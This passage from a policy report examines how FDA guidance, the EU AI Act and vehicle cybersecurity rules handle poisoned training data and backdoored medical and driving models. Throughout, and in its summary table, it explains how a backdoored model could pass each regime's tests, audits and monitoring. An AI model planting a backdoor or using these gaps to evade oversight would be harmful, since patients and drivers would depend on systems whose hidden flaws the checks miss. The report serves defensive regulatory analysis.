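FDA put finalising the draft guidance on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it had become a top priority for the following 12 months. Even the final version will not be binding. FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and manufacturers may use another approach that meets the law.

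In the draft, FDA asks manufacturers for much of the information that an investigator would need after an attack. This includes the clinical sites that supplied data, the collection dates, the annotators' expertise and instructions, and the methods for settling disagreements between annotators and controlling dataset versions. FDA recommends that annotators work without seeing one another's decisions, which limits what one dishonest annotator can do. It also recommends test data that developers can't access, generally from different sites than the training data.

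Much of this advice is about honest mistakes. The draft calls for a description of the controls against "human error" during data collection. It also warns that a model can learn to associate a ruler with melanoma if photographs of the disease tend to include one, and that developers may not notice if the test photographs have the same flaw. Such an association resembles the pen-mark backdoor but arises by accident. Comparing results by hospital and camera brand, as FDA recommends, could expose the association if it varied between sites, but could not expose a backdoor triggered by a patch that appears in no test image.

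The section on cybersecurity does deal with deliberate attacks. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider authenticating and cleaning their data, looking for anomalies and using hashes. At a minimum, it wants them to explain how fuzz testing and penetration testing address the model's risks. In fuzz testing, engineers feed malformed inputs to software to see whether it fails, while in penetration testing they try to break in. A penetration test might reveal that outsiders can write to the image archive, but neither test normally checks how the model responds to a well-formed scan that contains a trigger.

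A hospital's routine monitoring wouldn't fill this gap. NSA advises that a gradual loss of accuracy more likely indicates data drift and an abrupt change more likely indicates an attack, but a backdoor planted before release may cause neither.

According to the FDA, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires companies to submit cybersecurity information when they seek authorisation for a "cyber device", which is roughly a device with software that can connect to the internet. The information must include a list of the device's software components. Training images aren't software components, so a manufacturer can submit a complete list without mentioning where its images came from.

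FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance from February, explains how companies can meet this duty. It covers threat modelling, risk assessment and third-party software. But Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations aren't binding and don't mandate specific technical measures. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the new version added no technical requirements and mainly brought the text into line with revised quality management rules.

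The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, published a more specific document, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515:2025). It covers threats from data collection to maintenance. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, it lists 15 types of threat, including poisoning that introduces backdoors, and gives advice on threat modelling for machine learning. Arnett (2026) reports that the FDA's recognition of the document took effect on 19 February 2026. Recognition lets manufacturers refer to the document in their applications but doesn't require them to follow it. Arnett also notes that hospitals can ask suppliers about it before they buy.

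FDA reviewers may demand more than the formal status of these documents suggests. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that sells advice to device makers on such demands, reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data control and poisoning, but gives no figures. Some of the questions concern products that don't connect to the internet and have only a USB port. A company that can't answer its reviewer risks a delay whether or not the guidance is binding.

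### Retraining under a plan approved in advance

Medical software used to need a new application for many changes to its model. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a company get planned changes authorised together with the original device. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the plan describes each change, the methods for managing data and for retraining and testing the model, and the likely effect on safety. It may also need to cover cybersecurity risks.

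A company's plan for retraining its model could help an attacker. If a hospital starts sending altered scans after the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can retrain on them and release the new model without another application. The company still has to run the tests in its plan, but a backdoored model would normally pass tests of ordinary accuracy. The riskiest plan would be one that let the company add data from new hospitals without checking them separately.

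The same plan could also speed up a repair. A company that had listed "remove a data source and retrain" as a planned change might release a clean model within weeks. It would need to have anticipated the repair, because companies must implement the changes exactly as planned, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems. Developers must document where the data came from and how they collected and labelled it, examine it for bias and gaps, and make it as free of errors as possible for its purpose. The requirement on errors covers wrong labels planted by an attacker, but it might not cover a correctly labelled scan to which an attacker has added a faint trigger.

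Article 15 is more direct, requiring high-risk systems to withstand attacks and, "where appropriate", to include measures that prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. This is the clearest binding text on the subject, though it leaves the choice of measures to the developer. The article's general duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover an annotation supplier, who is authorised to edit labels. A regulator could reasonably apply the sentence on data poisoning to suppliers and employees, because that sentence doesn't repeat the limit.

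Neither article binds medical software yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Act as adopted in 2024 treats medical devices and vehicles differently. Medical AI that needs an outside assessment under device law counts as high-risk, and Articles 10 and 15 apply to it directly. The assessor can access the training data and can run its own tests if the manufacturer's are inadequate. That is more than the FDA's draft provides for, although an assessor who doesn't know the trigger would have as much difficulty detecting a backdoor as anyone else. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the lighter arrangement that covers vehicles.

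Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under vehicle law. Until those rules exist, a carmaker's duties on poisoned training data come from general vehicle security rules.

### Vehicle rules

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The EU, Japan and several other countries apply it, but the US does not. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing security risks, and separate approval for each type of vehicle. It must show that it manages risks from suppliers, and it must test its protections. The approval authority also tests a vehicle to confirm that the carmaker has installed the protections it described.

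The regulation's list of threats includes staff who abuse their access, attacks on the carmaker's servers and tampered software updates, but it doesn't mention training data. A carmaker could still treat a poisoned dataset as a supplier risk or an insider attack, and an inspector could still ask about it, but they would have to think of it themselves. Protections against tampered updates wouldn't stop a backdoored model, because it reaches the car in a file signed by the carmaker.

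ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard that carmakers often use to show that they meet Regulation 155. Under the standard, engineers list what an attacker might target, work out possible attack routes, and rate each route by how feasible and harmful it would be. The standard also calls for agreements that divide security work between the carmaker and its suppliers, and these could set rules for an annotation company. But it has no specific requirements for training data, so the analysis covers poisoning only if the engineers list the dataset as a target.

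ISO/PAS 8800 is also voluntary and has the opposite weakness. It covers datasets in detail but is mainly about safety, not deliberate attacks. A company's security team could follow ISO/SAE 21434 while its data team follows ISO/PAS 8800, each assuming the other had dealt with poisoning. An obvious remedy is to list the training set as a target in the security analysis and add the resulting controls to the dataset's requirements.

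### Is there a gap?

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What it asks for | How a backdoored model could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Yes, for cyber devices | Mainly documents | The component list needn't cover training images |
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Documents, fuzz and penetration tests | The tests don't include the trigger |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Mainly threat models and risk assessments | The controls look sound but missed the poison |
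| AAMI CR515 | No | Threat modelling for machine learning | The maker lists poisoning but fails to find it |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | No | A plan with its own tests | Ordinary accuracy stays high |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, but not yet in force for these duties | Documents and protective measures, with possible outside tests | The assessor doesn't know the trigger |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | An audit and vehicle tests | The model arrives in a genuine update |
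| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Risk analysis and security tests | Engineers leave the dataset out |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Evidence about data and model safety | The poisoned data looks adequate |
| NSA guidance | No | Signatures, records and data checks | The poison came before the signature |

Some in the industry think general duties are already enough. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reported that two major trade associations considered the FDA's draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. They objected to the draft as a whole, not specifically to its few lines on poisoning, but the same argument applies to those lines. A manufacturer that must manage cybersecurity risks has to consider poisoning even if no rule mentions it. General duties also adapt to new attacks, while a fixed list of tests can become outdated and encourage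 companies to do only what is on it.

Others think current rules and guidance are incomplete. AAMI (2026) describes CR515 as written "to fill existing gaps in industry guidance", and Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests against deliberate attacks. Current rules let a company decide for itself whether poisoning is a serious risk, and since there are no known cases in driving or medicine, it could easily rate the risk as low and do little more. The FDA generally doesn't check compliance with its quality-system rules when it reviews a device under the common 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is equivalent to one already on sale. A reviewer may therefore read a description of the data controls without checking whether staff follow them.

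The general duties are broad enough to cover poisoning, so the gap is mostly in the evidence regulators ask for. A mandatory backdoor test would only partly close this gap, because no detector works against every possible attack, and a pass might give false reassurance. Regulators could instead test the pipeline. With the developer's agreement, an assessor could add a few hundred marked but harmless samples to a supplier's delivery, count how many reach the training set, and ask the developer to trace and remove them before training. This would measure how well the controls work without anyone having to guess an attacker's trigger.
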